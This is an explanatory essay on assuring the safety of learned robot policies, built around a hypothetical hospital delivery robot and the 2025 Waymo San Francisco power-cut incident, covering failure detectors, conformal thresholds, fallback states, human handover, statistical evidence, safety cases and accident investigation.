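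The supervisor prevents only the harm that its designers defined. A limit on stopping distance, for example, won't prevent the robot from taking medicine to the wrong ward. It also won't prevent harm that the robot causes by stopping, such as blocking a resuscitation team or holding a fire door open.

The designers could count a blocked corridor as unsafe, but then some states in which the robot stands still would fall outside *K*, and braking would no longer be enough to keep it safe. The simple controller would have to find a place to go and drive there, past obstacles, with sensors that may be faulty. To do that, it would need some of the abilities that made the complex controller impossible to verify.

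### Noticing that something is wrong

Ideally the robot would recognise trouble before the brakes were needed. One approach measures how far the current camera image is from anything in the training data and treats a large distance as a warning. *SAFE* (2025) argues that this is too strict for general-purpose models, which constantly meet new tasks and succeed at some of them. In a hospital, such a detector would raise the alarm over harmless changes such as balloons and new floor mats.

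*SAFE* instead looks for signs of failure inside a VLA. The researchers ran three models on many tasks, labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and recorded the numbers each model computed internally at every step. Then they trained a very small network to turn those numbers into a failure score. When a robot dropped a pot halfway through one task, the numbers quickly moved into a region they also occupied during failures at quite different tasks. This overlap is why a detector trained on some tasks may work on others.

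The robot's movements can also be a sign that something is wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel that checks for erratic behaviour. For example, if a policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later on the right, the robot may drive straight into it. This check is less useful in the corridor, because a policy that has mistaken the drip line for floor will probably steer the robot over it smoothly.

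### Deciding when to ask for help

Any failure score needs a threshold above which the robot stops and asks for help. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold so that one kind of error stays below a target rate. Hospital staff could apply it like this:

1. Collect 99 deliveries that went well. These are the calibration cases.
2. Note the highest failure score during each delivery, and sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
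3. Choose an error target. With a target of 10%, the robot may ask for help needlessly on at most 10% of the deliveries that would have gone well.
4. Add one to the number of cases and multiply by 90%. This gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
5. On each new delivery, have the robot ask for help if its score rises above the threshold.

The extra one in step 4 stands for the new delivery. If that delivery is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it takes one of the last ten places, and so lies above the threshold, is 10 in 100.

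The guarantee limits false alarms however poor the score is, but it doesn't limit how many failures the robot misses. If the scores were random, needless requests would still stay at 10%, but the robot would also ask for help in only 10% of the deliveries that were going wrong. To limit missed failures, staff could calibrate on 99 failed deliveries and have the robot ask for help whenever its score reached the tenth smallest of those. It would then ask in at least 90% of similar failures, but few hospitals would want to wait for 99 failures to collect the data.

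The 10% is also an average over all deliveries. If one delivery in five is at night, the robot could ask needlessly on 2% of daytime deliveries and 42% of night-time ones and still meet its target, but night staff would soon learn to ignore its questions.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that the new delivery is like the calibration cases. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones wouldn't change the probabilities. A novel situation may well violate this assumption. None of the 99 deliveries involved a person on the floor, so the guarantee doesn't cover one that does. The robot may give the scene a very high score and ask for help. But if the model classifies the patient as a laundry bag, the score may stay far below the threshold, and the robot will go ahead. Staff can't tell from the 10% figure which will happen.

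### How well the detectors work

*SAFE* used a version of this method whose threshold changes during a task, because a score that is normal near the end may be a warning sign at the start. The researchers measured the detector by the chance that it gives a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one, which would be 50% for guessing. In simulation, the version that did best on unfamiliar tasks reached 78% on them and 81% on tasks like those in its training data. The strongest rival method reached 74% on unfamiliar tasks. A check on the consistency of the robot's actions, similar to Sentinel's, averaged 65%, ranging from 48% to 85% depending on the model and the test.

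At 78%, the detector still puts the two attempts in the wrong order about one time in five. That is much better than chance, but a hospital couldn't rely on the detector alone.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested what happens when new scenes differ from the calibration cases. They collected extra attempts with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, and used these both to train the detector and to set its threshold. To compare detectors, they used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

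| Model and setting | *SAFE* | With the extra attempts | An alarm on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The extra attempts helped in every setting. On the real arm with π0, though, both detectors did worse than one that always raised the alarm, which scores well because more than half of the attempts failed. The table's figures are averages over nine thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold would do better. Even so, a detector's results in simulation are clearly a poor guide to its results on a real machine. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that it may fail if the robot meets changes unlike the ones they collected, which are the changes that matter most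 for the hospital.

An alarm must also come in time. If it sounds after the wheels have crossed the drip line, it can only help people investigate what happened. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore evaluates whether a detector identifies when a failure begins, not only whether an attempt fails.

### Choosing a fallback state

Once a robot detects trouble, it needs a fallback state, a condition in which it can wait when it can't continue safely. For many machines the obvious choice is to stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a drone that inspects mines shouldn't hover in a shaft until its battery runs out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes such a drone, which flies without satellite navigation and is meant to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. Its developers also had to consider the hazards of the return flight, since a collision with the mine's equipment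 could, in the worst case, start a fire.

The delivery robot needs more than one fallback state, because each is harmful somewhere:

| Fallback state | Where it suits | Harm it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the spot | A person or something fragile is just ahead | Blocks a narrow corridor |
| Pull over to the wall | The corridor is wide and the sensors work | Hits something the sensors missed on the way |
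| Go back the way it came | The route behind was clear a moment ago | Delays the medicine |
| Clear the doorway, then stop | The robot is in a fire door or an elevator | Moves when it may be faulty |

The robot should stop about two metres from the patient, as close to the wall as it can get without passing anything it has failed to identify. Stopping in a fire doorway, however, would be a mistake. The robot therefore needs information about its surroundings even to fail safely, and a designer who lists the fallback states will eventually leave one out.

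The car industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a similar idea. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, Smith says, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, not Level 4.

### Handing over to a person

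After a robot stops safely, its medicine is still undelivered and the patient is still on the floor, so somebody has to take over the decision. In 2009, two American researchers proposed a replacement for Asimov's law of self-protection: a robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as doing so also provides a smooth transfer of control to others. Designers should work out beforehand which kinds of situation call for a transfer, and make it part of the role of each person and machine involved. The researchers warned that developers who focus only on autonomy tend to underestimate surprises and so neglect the transfer.

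A smooth transfer doesn't always give people complete control. The researchers thought it could be right to stop a person from overriding the machine when there is very little time to react. On the delivery robot, for example, a nurse could choose a new route but could not switch off the brakes.

According to Sifakis, drivers at Level 3 may take their eyes off the road but must be prepared to respond to a "request to intervene". This is a problem because a passive driver has to take over suddenly. The delivery robot would create the same problem if it asked for help while it was moving. At 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 30 metres while a nurse spent 20 seconds looking at the picture, and the nurse might then get the blame for the result. The robot should therefore stop before it asks for help.

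The request should contain enough information for a person to decide quickly, such as the picture, the robot's location and its proposed move. It should also include what the robot will do if nobody replies, such as calling a second phone after one minute and going back to the pharmacy after three.

Somebody also has to be free to answer when a robot asks for help. Average demand is a bad guide to staffing when a single event can make every robot ask at once. Suppose the hospital has ten robots that each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes to handle. One person can easily keep up, since the requests take only 20 minutes of every hour. But if the lights fail and all ten robots ask at the same time, the last one waits 20 minutes for its answer.

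### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo learned this on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's designers had foreseen this problem. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which Waymo published a few days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car may ask a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

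A Waymo product director told a city hearing that early in the power cut, the cars mostly took their turn and drove on, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Later in the evening, more cars met more dark signals, and their requests for confirmation built up into a backlog. Cars waited at the junctions for answers with their hazard lights on.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for two minutes or longer. Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, so the figure probably counts some cars more than once. At two minutes or more each, 1,500 stops add up to at least 50 hours of standing in the road.

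Some of the cars also blocked one another. Smith notes that staff may need to free particular cars first in such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently. A car at the back of a queue may be unable to move even if it receives its answer promptly.

At least three of the stopped Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's line for emergency crews waited 53 minutes. A Waymo representative later told the state regulator that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

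Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a Waymo car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

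A single car meeting a dark traffic light was nothing new, but so many cars meeting one at the same time was, and no car's sensors could have detected that. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Koopman is right that a better-staffed help desk would have shortened the queue. But the cars' software also made them wait in the junction instead of pulling over, a fallback that was tolerable only while the help desk answered quickly.

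In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for regulators to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman adds that an earthquake would have been worse than the outage. An earthquake might also cut the wireless links, leaving the extra staff unable to help, so the cars would need a fallback state they could reach without remote help.

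### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had far fewer cars, and that the requests had worked in smaller power cuts. It began sending all its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and update its training for emergency crews. At the hearing in March 2026, it said it had also improved staffing for major incidents and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

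The company would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many staff it had added. It also did not commit to connecting its software to the fire department's notices of areas to avoid, although these would give the cars information they can't gather themselves.

The software update lets the cars make more of these decisions without a person. That is probably the right choice for dark traffic lights, because the cars had already crossed thousands of them and the human check had become the main cause of the trouble. But the update applies to a situation that Waymo now knows about. In November 2026, heavy rain flooded some of San Francisco's streets, and Waymo's cars again stopped in the road. One stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026).

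Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. and told riders it would return as the weather improved (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). The forecast allowed the company to narrow the operating domain in advance this time, instead of relying on each car to recognise deep water. A hospital can likewise keep its delivery robots in the pharmacy while engineers test the emergency generator, but it can't know in advance when a patient will fall.

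## Judging whether the robot is ready for situations nobody listed

Before the delivery robot leaves the pharmacy, somebody has to decide that it is ready. Its makers can test it with every bed, door and wet floor on their list, but those tests give little evidence of how it will handle a patient lying in a corridor with a drip. A long trial in a real building will include some situations that nobody planned. Engineers can count how often such situations arise and how often the robot fails, and use both counts to estimate how much trouble to expect after the trial.

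### The rule of three

Suppose the robot makes *n* deliveries without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a robot that fails rarely will often have a long clean run. If each delivery fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

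(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a robot makes *n* deliveries without a failure, its testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 deliveries and 0.1% after 3,000.

The rule works for hours too. To show that the robots fail less than once in a million hours, the makers need 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 10 hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 474 days. The same fleet would need more than 800 years to show that it meets the aircraft standard of one failure in a billion hours.

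The rule covers unlisted situations without anyone having to name them, as long as they arise as often in the trial as they will afterwards. It can also put an upper limit on how often a particular situation arises. If none of 20,000 deliveries involves a person on the floor, the hospital can be 95% confident that this happens less than once in about 6,700 deliveries. But those deliveries don't show whether the robot will cope when it does happen.

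### When the count has to start again

A software update can make the earlier hours irrelevant. Philip Koopman told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. If the makers followed this strictly, the robot fleet would have to run for another 300 days each time. They may argue, often correctly, that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, but their figure then depends on that argument as well as on the counted hours.

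A trial also provides little evidence of how a robot will perform in new surroundings. For example, a robot tested on surgical wards may not be ready for a children's ward, where visitors are shorter and leave toys on the floor.

Dependence between trials is easier to overlook. If all 1,000 robots work in one city, their 3 million hours contain only 300 days of that city's weather and power supply. If no city-wide event makes the robots fail in that time, the rule of three, applied to days, shows only that such events happen less than once in 100 days. A trial that gives strong evidence about faults that affect one robot can therefore give very weak evidence about faults that affect all of them together.

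Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark traffic signals during the San Francisco power cut, but those crossings were not independent trials, because the cars ran the same software on the same evening and relied on the same overloaded help desk.

### How often something new will turn up

A log of past events can also show how much of the future will be unfamiliar. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate uses only the number of kinds of event that appear exactly once in the log:

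chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all logged events).

Suppose the hospital has logged 10,000 events, such as a blocked door or a visitor stepping in front of the robot, and 40 kinds of event appear only once. The estimated chance that the next event is a new kind is then 40/10,000, or 1 in 250. At 50 events a day, staff should expect a new kind about every five days.

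Forty of the 10,000 events in the log are the only ones of their kind, so each would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. This method works because the next event will be compared with the log in much the same way, which makes its chance of being new about 40 in 10,000.

If the makers fix the robot's response to all 40, the estimate stays the same, because it concerns kinds that nobody has seen yet. It falls only as the log grows and fewer kinds have appeared only once. It also depends on how staff sort events. If they file the patient under "obstacle", the log will contain no new kind. The estimate treats a carnival balloon and a drip line alike, so the hospital can't use it to predict how much harm the new events will do.

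### Why rare kinds can dominate the remaining risk

Testing removes common hazards much faster than rare ones. Suppose a hospital has 10 common hazards, each arising once in 1,000 deliveries, and 10,000 rare ones, each arising once in 10 million. Together, the common hazards arise once in 100 deliveries and the rare ones once in 1,000, so rare hazards account for about 9% of the times a hazard arises.

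After 20,000 deliveries, each common hazard has arisen about 20 times. The makers study these cases and prevent 99% of the resulting failures. In the same period, the robot has encountered only about 20 of the 10,000 rare hazards. Even if the makers fix all 20, the other rare hazards will cause about 91% of the remaining failures. The fleet would need almost 7 million deliveries to encounter half of the rare hazards.

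The total risk has fallen by about nine-tenths, but further work on the common hazards can now remove very little. The makers can't work on each rare hazard because they haven't met most of them, so general protections, such as a low speed limit or a soft bumper, become more valuable. The makers could at least use the Good–Turing estimate to see how often new kinds of hazard will appear. With about 20 rare kinds each seen once in 20,000 deliveries, it correctly gives one new kind per 1,000 deliveries.

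### What 271 million robotaxi miles show

Robotaxis have by far the largest public record of robots working among people who never agreed to a trial. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

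| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the most serious category, this means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

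These are the company's own calculations, although it publishes the data behind them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found a smaller but still large difference in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study released as a preprint by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often report nothing, so they read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

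### Objections to the comparison

Zipper's strongest objection concerns deaths. When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Two crashes are far too few to compare reliably with the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, although simple division makes Waymo look worse. They are compatible with anything from one fatal crash in 18 million miles to one in 520 million. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that it beats the average. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

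Several researchers object to the comparison group. Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate than theirs doesn't make a car "safe". Sober professional drivers would be a harder test, but nobody has a sound comparison with them yet. Researchers in New York tried one in July 2026 and then retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

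Robotaxis also travel empty much of the time, which leaves fewer people inside to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had no one in them. This probably explains part of the fall in injuries, but it can't explain most of it. Crashes that set off airbags also fell by 82%, and airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard.

Waymo's totals also combine results from many versions of its software. The company replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and it did drive more than four-fifths of its miles after the end of 2024. Even so, the total is evidence about those versions as a group, and only indirectly about the version someone will ride in next week.

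The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* accuses Zipper of conflating Waymo with robotaxis in general. The article is right that a city deciding whether to admit Waymo should look at Waymo's record. By the same reasoning, other companies can't use that record as evidence that their robotaxis are safe. Teoh and colleagues add that the results may not hold in Waymo's future locations.

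The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong for the cities and roads it covers. It is much weaker for novel situations, partly because crash rates leave out other failures, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything. Koopman expects the public to keep judging robotaxis by individual incidents, whatever the averages show, particularly when a car endangers schoolchildren. This is reasonable if an incident reveals a fault that every car in the fleet shares.

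### Two standards for unknown hazards

After the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators should demand some sort of proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). No company can observe its robotaxis in 300 independent earthquakes, so the proof would have to be an argument supported by several kinds of evidence. Two standards describe how to build such an argument.

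ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm caused by a system in which nothing has broken. The delivery robot's scanner is an example, because it works perfectly but its beam passes above the drip line. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting how the system is used. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and long drives in varied conditions. Since they can never show that they have found every hazard, they set a target for the remaining risk in advance, argue that they have met it, and keep monitoring the system after release.

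UL 4600, an American standard whose main author was Koopman, covers autonomous products that work without a human driver. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. It also contains long lists of hazards and mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why they needn't. They must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case, and track them once the product is in use. For example, a claim that the robot loses sight of the floor once a month has failed if it happens daily, even if nobody has been hurt.

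### What a safety case must argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what six British regulatory and assurance bodies at a 2024 workshop expected a safety case to contain. They expected it to cover fallback states as well as normal operation, and to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Developers should also show that operators can intervene in practice, that the safety system is independent of the AI, and that they considered several designs. The bodies expected testing in simulation and in restricted physical settings before wider release, and more evidence for robots with more complex jobs.

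Part of a safety case for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps clear of people on the floor and anything attached to them | 300 staged trials with volunteers and tubing, without contact | A wheel touching a tube on a ward |
| It can stop within the floor it sees to be clear | Brake tests on wet and dry floors | A stop longer than the calculated distance |
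| Staff answer its requests in time | A drill in which all the robots ask at once | A request that waits more than two minutes |
| New kinds of event are rare | The Good–Turing estimate from the trial | New kinds arriving faster than estimated |

Staged trials can save a lot of time. Suppose the robot comes across a patient on the floor once in 10,000 deliveries. By the rule of three, 300 staged trials without contact put its failure rate in such scenes below 1%, so it should harm a patient in this way less than once in a million deliveries. Showing the same thing through ordinary deliveries alone would take 3 million of them. The time saved depends on how closely the staged scenes resemble real ones, and on somebody thinking to stage them. Only the last row of the table concerns situations that nobody has thought of.

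A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong. The people who write it usually want the robot approved, and they may not notice an assumption they all share. This is a good reason for UL 4600 to require independent assessors and continued measurement. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem and says much current practice is copied from conventional machines.

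Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case and a review of each software version before release. It uses crash statistics afterwards to check that this process works. The statistics can't replace the safety case, because a new version hasn't driven any miles when Waymo decides whether to release it.

### Acceptable misalignment

However good the safety case, some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Van Lier and colleagues argue that designers can't fully align a robot with human values. People disagree about who may choose the values, the values conflict and change, and no one knows how to encode them completely. Making the robot as well aligned as possible doesn't settle the matter either, since the best available robot may still be unacceptable. They therefore propose three conditions for accepting the residual risk, the risk that remains after all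 protective measures:

- **Limited.** There are credible limits to the harm. Likelihood and severity matter, but so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm can be undone, and whether small harms could add up. Frequent failures may be tolerable if they are contained and easy to repair, while a small chance of catastrophe may not be.
- **Justified.** The people who impose the risk can defend it publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. Wide acceptance isn't enough, because people may accept a technology for lack of information or alternatives.
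- **Modifiable.** People can revise the judgement. The paper's example is a playground that was safe until hotter summers made the equipment burn children.

Release then proceeds in four stages. First, developers make the robot reliable and ensure its appearance doesn't mislead people, for instance by removing eyes that can't see. Next, a group that includes practitioners, regulators and ethicists lists what could go wrong in a particular setting. The group can accept the risk, reject it or demand changes, including changes to the building. In the third stage, an organisation such as a hospital introduces the robot gradually, with named overseers, and works out which learned behaviours to permit. In the last stage, the robot enters private homes, where the permitted behaviours limit what it may learn.

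The delivery robot would start with a plain notice that it can't see thin objects near the floor, so that nurses don't credit it with a colleague's eyesight. The expert group might then require a second sensor. After that, the hospital could expand the robot's operating domain in steps and set a statistical condition for each:

| Where the robot works | Clean deliveries before the next step | Failure rate shown |
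|---|---|---|
| Basement corridors used only by staff | 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| One ward, by day, with a nurse on call | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| All wards, day and night | 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

The count starts again at each step because the surroundings have changed. The figures are only an illustration, since van Lier and colleagues give no numbers. This is a practical weakness of the framework, because without a number or some other test agreed beforehand, a hospital that has already paid for the robots can easily call almost any result acceptable.

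### Who decides what is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues leave open who should oversee the stages and what laws would make companies follow them. They object to value alignment partly because nobody has clear authority to choose the values, but their own proposal has the same difficulty, since somebody must choose the expert group and its members must weigh the same disputed values.

The hospital saves staff time and the manufacturer makes a sale, while the patient on the floor bears most of the danger and has no chance to refuse it. Future patients can't attend the group's meetings, but the hospital could give former patients and ward nurses seats in the group, publish its reasons, and let it halt the robots without management's permission. These steps don't secure each patient's consent, but hospitals already impose risks without it when they choose floor coverings or night staffing.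 Legal approval may still be necessary, but it doesn't show that the group judged fairly.

### Can harm be bounded if learning is open-ended?

The framework is meant for robots that keep learning, including those with no fixed limit on what they learn. Van Lier and colleagues base their hope on animals, which "act unpredictably in a predictable manner". A dog's owner can't predict its every move but knows roughly what it might do, given its body, past and surroundings.

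The robot's body is the most dependable of these limits. A speed cap of 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.5 reduces the energy of a collision to a ninth, whatever the robot has learned. A robot without arms can't learn to open the medicine cupboard. But physical limits protect against only some harms, and a slow robot can still wrongly learn that tubes are safe to cross.

For those harms, the framework depends on the boundary of permitted behaviours, but it doesn't explain how engineers would enforce that boundary on a learning system. If the boundary is a list of behaviours seen during the hospital trial, it has the same gap as a list of situations. A runtime supervisor could enforce a general limit, such as a minimum distance from anything attached to a person, but only if the sensors detect the attachment.

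Continual learning also weakens the statistical evidence. If each of the 1,000 robots changes its own policy every night, no version has more than 10 hours of evidence. Ten hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3 an hour. The hospital could pool the hours if it had reason to believe that the nightly changes were harmless, but the trial was supposed to establish that. It is more practical to stop the learning during each stage of release.

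So limits outside the learning system can bound some of the harm an open-ended learner might cause. For harms those limits don't cover, the hospital has to rely on noticing trouble early and being able to withdraw the robots. Keeping the judgement modifiable therefore depends partly on staffing, because a hospital that has dismissed its porters will struggle to deliver medicines if it withdraws the robots.

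## Tracing an unforeseen act back to human choices

Suppose the hospital accepts the remaining risk, and one night the robot pulls out a patient's drip line. Somebody has to tell the patient why, so an investigator has to find the human decisions behind the robot's training, permissions and deployment. An article on AIhub warns that blaming a failure on a system's autonomy, for example by saying that the robot chose its own route, draws attention away from those decisions.

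### From the act to the choice

The investigator can work backwards in four steps:

1. Reconstruct what the robot sensed and did, with its readings, map, plans and wheel movements on one timeline.
2. Find the component that settled the act. Replay the recorded readings through the same software, correct one component's output at a time, and see whether the robot still crosses the line.
3. Find the requirement, training data or setting that produced the faulty output.
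4. Ask who chose that, and what they knew when they chose it.

With the shin-height scanner, the replay shows that the drip line was missing from the robot's map. If the investigator draws the line on the map by hand, the robot turns back. If she leaves the map alone and makes the planner keep the robot further from obstacles, it still crosses. The robot therefore crossed because the line was missing from its map. According to a design document, the scanner was placed at shin height so that its beam would catch the frames of parked beds. An engineer proposed that height and a manager approved it.

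The fourth step can greatly change what the hospital has to tell the patient. If a nurse had reported three weeks earlier that the robot had dragged a charging cable along the ward, and the manager had read the report, the hospital would have to say that it had been warned.

Correcting one component at a time can mislead an investigator when either of two faults is enough to cause the act. Suppose a newer robot has camera software that labels the line as floor and a planner that ignores anything thinner than a centimetre. Correcting only the label makes no difference because the planner still ignores the line, and correcting only the planner makes no difference because the line is still labelled as floor. An investigator who tried only single corrections would wrongly conclude that neither component was at fault, so she also has to test both corrections together.

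### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

None of this works unless somebody kept the right records before the accident. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* asks developers to document their design choices and keep audit trails. For the delivery robot, investigators would need at least these:

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and decision log | Readings, map, chosen and rejected routes, and supervisor overrides, all on one clock | Whether the robot missed the line or detected it and crossed anyway |
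| Versions | Software, model parameters, map, settings and any random starting numbers | Whether a replay uses the same robot that was in the corridor |
| Training data history | Sources, labels, exclusions and approvals | Whether the data included people on the floor |
| Requirements linked to tests | Each requirement, the reason for it, its tests and their results | Whether anyone had considered tubing |
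| Remote assistance | The picture the helper saw, the question, the answer, the delays and what the robot did next | Whether the helper or the software made the decision |

A record of what remote helpers tell a robot matters because a helper's mistake can look like a software fault. When a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus, investigators could trace the error to a remote worker's wrong information only because they could find out what the worker had told the car.

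The robot needs to log continuously. Many vehicle recorders save only the few seconds around a crash, but this robot wouldn't detect that it had pulled out a drip line, so nothing would trigger such a recording. The hospital has to keep the log until staff have had time to discover and report any harm. If the robot learns on the ward, the hospital also needs a daily copy of the robot's control policy, because the version that pulled out the line may no longer exist by the next morning.

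The records should name people, too. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that hospitals require "accountability-chain documentation" before they authorise an AI system. This would list who is responsible for developing the model, integrating it, checking it locally, monitoring it, training users, reviewing incidents and suspending it, and where one party hands over to the next. Those handovers are easy to neglect. For example, the robot's maker and the hospital may each assume that the other checked for night-time hazards.

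Software can have too many handovers for anyone to trace afterwards. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes an AI agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, so no one can easily reconstruct the chain. If the robot's planner calls other models, each call should carry an identifier that links it to the delivery.

*Let Me Take Over* argues that transparency helps people trace an act to those responsible but doesn't guarantee accountability. For example, a hospital can keep a perfect log without giving anyone a duty to read it.

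### Where tracing stops in a learned policy

Some robots are designed so that their decisions are easy to trace. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes DAISY, a prototype robot for emergency departments that collects patients' symptoms and vital signs and suggests diagnoses and tests. It applies rules that clinicians specified, so that others can examine its reasoning. If it suggests the wrong test, an investigator can look for the rule behind the suggestion and ask whoever wrote that rule about it.

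In a learned policy, the same search ends at the parameters θ, which nobody chose individually. Training adjusted them all in response to the whole dataset, so the act usually can't be traced to a single recording either.

Investigators can still experiment on the policy. They can erase the drip line from the recorded picture and replay the scene. If the robot moves exactly as before, the line had no effect on its movement. They can also swap the patient for a laundry bag, or search the training data for people lying down. They could retrain the policy without part of its data, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5, but this is expensive and shows only the combined effect of everything removed.

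Such tests might show that the policy moved as it would have for a laundry bag, and that nobody had included examples of people on the floor in the training data. The hospital could then trace the act to whoever chose the data, which may be all it needs. But this wouldn't explain why this policy crossed the line when another one trained on the same recordings from different starting numbers might have stopped.

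In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. The causes include the model's tendency to invent facts and the decision to use it for health advice, but nobody can trace the answer to a particular parameter or setting. Hilbert treats this as a lack of evidence, since the harm was foreseeable, and would require the company to prove it took enough care.

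Sometimes nobody needs to look inside the model to establish fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior points out that a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light. That works when the act is plainly wrong, but a robot driving through a gap that looked clear is a less obvious case, so the hospital would still need the log.

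### Explanations that the model writes itself

People can also ask a robot with an onboard language model why it crossed the line, and it may reply that the corridor looked clear. But the reply is model output, and training rewards plausible text whether or not it describes the computation that moved the wheels. If a separate model writes the reply, that model may have no access to the computation.

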